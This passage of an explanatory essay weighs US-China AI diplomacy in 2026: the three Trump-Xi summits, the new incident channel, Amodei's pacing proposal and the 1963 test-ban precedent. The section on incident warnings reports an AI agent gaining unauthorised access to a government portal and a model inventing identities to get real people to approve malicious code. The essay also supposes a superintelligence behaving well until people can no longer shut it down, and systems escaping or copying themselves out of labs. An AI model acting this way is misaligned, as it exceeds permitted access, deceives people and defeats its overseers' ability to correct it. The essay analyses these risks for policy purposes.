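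China's official language has since become more alarmed. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It described frontier models as already showing signs of slipping out of human control and raised the possibility that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered this the strongest statement about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay matters because Party journals help officials learn what they may say and take seriously, but it doesn't commit China to stopping anything.

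In the model, the leading state should be easier to persuade to accept limits. But in 2026 China, which was behind, talked more about limits than the United States, whose president rejected them. The two governments may see the danger differently, or China may have little to lose by calling for caution, since a general slowdown would help it catch up. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right until someone offers China a limit that would also bind its own labs.

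Chinese alarm wouldn't be enough to secure an agreement, even if it were sincere. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning and each government has its own view of *C*, an American government that put *C* below 0.4 would race even if China paused. China would then do better by racing too, unless it put *C* above about 13.

### What the talks have produced

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At their first summit, in Beijing, the two governments seem to have begun discussing AI safety protocols but didn't agree on any, according to CSIS's *A Summit of Equals*. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the meeting almost unfruitful on science and technology.

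The United States and China had held official talks on AI only once, in Geneva in May 2024 when Biden was president, before the Trump administration held its first AI dialogue with China in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that this dialogue took place around the time of Xi's state visit to Washington, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After the visit, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents involving AI. Their statements are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

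*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI unchanged. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum may prove as useful as the summit's AI talks, especially if one government ever suspected the other of sabotaging its data centres.

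Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The US and China would share ways of testing models before release and could alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans include no commitment to slow development. A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

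Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

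The next day, Bessent gave the clearest example of a guardrail. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The first promise would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements concern how armies use AI, so a state could keep them and still build a superintelligence.

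| Summit in 2026 | Words | Meetings and channels | Agreed limits on developing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Discussion of safety protocols | Plans for more talks | None |
| Washington, September | Xi for human control, Trump against new regulation | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel | None |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" and humans in military decisions | Continued work on the same dialogue and channel | None |

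The binding limits are those the United States has imposed on China. Days before Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said American labs had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reported that earlier that month Washington had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Chip controls slow a rival, but they give it no reason to think the United States would accept limits too.

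The dialogue still has some value. A year earlier the Trump administration had no official AI talks with China, and officials who have compared ways of testing models will find it easier to discuss inspections. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would at least move the talks towards obligations. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

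### Proposals to slow the pace

Some of the pressure for limits comes from the racing companies themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown and argued that it would need cooperation between the United States and China. He also warned against letting China become the dominant AI power.

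In November Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under the plan, the law would require outside testing and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait addresses AI speeding up its own development, the part of the race that worries many strategists most. Amodei opposes a general pause, so the plan is closer to racing carefully than to reaching an agreement first.

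The United States could start pacing alone, but it couldn't continue alone for long. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If Chinese labs didn't wait too, a lead of that length would cover two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits. After that, an American government that wanted to stay ahead would have to drop the rule or get China to adopt it. Pacing could therefore lead to an agreement if the United States used its first waits to negotiate.

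Voluntary delays have had little effect so far. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other work continues. The plan also has opponents close to President Trump. His adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

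### How a crisis led to limits in 1963

Rival governments have sometimes accepted limits soon after a frightening crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries came close to nuclear war. Messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, and in July they agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

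The treaty came only nine months after the crisis, but fear wasn't the only reason the two governments agreed. They had been negotiating about tests since 1958. The treaty needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests, and neither side had to give up any weapons. Voters already disliked fallout, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

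The test ban was narrow. Both countries kept testing underground, and the Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. France and China refused to sign. A similar AI treaty might ban the most visible experiments while development continued out of sight.

Hiroshima was a far more terrible demonstration of nuclear weapons than the Cuban missile crisis, but it made Stalin hurry to get his own bomb. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues, it raised *W*. The Cuban crisis raised *C* because it showed Kennedy and Khrushchev that their rivalry could kill them, however many bombs they had.

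An AI incident could intensify the race between governments or give them a shared reason for caution. If an American system found a way to track every Chinese submarine, Beijing would learn that being second is dangerous and would try harder to catch up. If a system escaped from a leading lab and did serious damage in both countries, each government would have a reason to fear its own project as well as its rival's. Many incidents would be ambiguous. A large cyberattack by an AI agent might look like a loss of control to the government whose lab built it and like an act of war to the victim.

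### Whether AI would give a warning early enough

The events of 2026 are a small test of how governments respond. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a security test and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. The next month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Fear of AI then became one of the main subjects of the Washington summit. The governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel within weeks but set no limits.

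A more harmful incident might move governments closer to agreement, but the most dangerous systems may give the least warning. A superintelligence that had its own aims and understood that people would shut it down would have good reason to behave well until they no longer could. Less capable systems are more likely to fail openly. The best hope is therefore that a weaker system causes enough harm to frighten governments but not so much that we can't recover, though nobody can count on that happening.

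An incident serious enough to make both governments want a treaty would also have to come early. Suppose there is a 30% chance of one each year, and that the governments then need either nine months to agree, as in 1963, or three. The table gives the chance that they agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

| Time until superintelligence | Agreement takes nine months | Agreement takes three months |
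|---|---|---|
| One year | 9% | 23% |
| Two years | 36% | 46% |
| Five years | 78% | 82% |

The 30% is only an illustration, and the chance might rise as AI becomes more capable, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If superintelligence is many years away, governments have time to move slowly. If it is a year away, preparing the treaty beforehand more than doubles the chance of finishing in time, although the odds are still poor. Waiting for a warning therefore works badly if superintelligence is close.

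Both governments also have to find out about the incident. Both were involved in the Cuban missile crisis, whereas an AI system's escape attempt might take place inside a single company's data centre. The company and its government would be tempted to keep quiet, since an announcement would reveal both how capable the system was and how poorly they controlled it. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. Within five months of the accident, governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. An AI accident would not send fallout across borders, so a foreign government might learn of it only from spies, whistleblowers or the country responsible.

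The new incident channel could help most here. If the two governments agreed in advance what to report, such as any system that copied itself out of a lab, a failure in one country could serve as a warning to both. Alerts would also need supporting evidence, because a rival might otherwise suspect a trick to make it slow down. The plans Bessent described cover tests and alerts, but a frightened government would also need to know where the other side's chips were and how to confirm that a training run had stopped.
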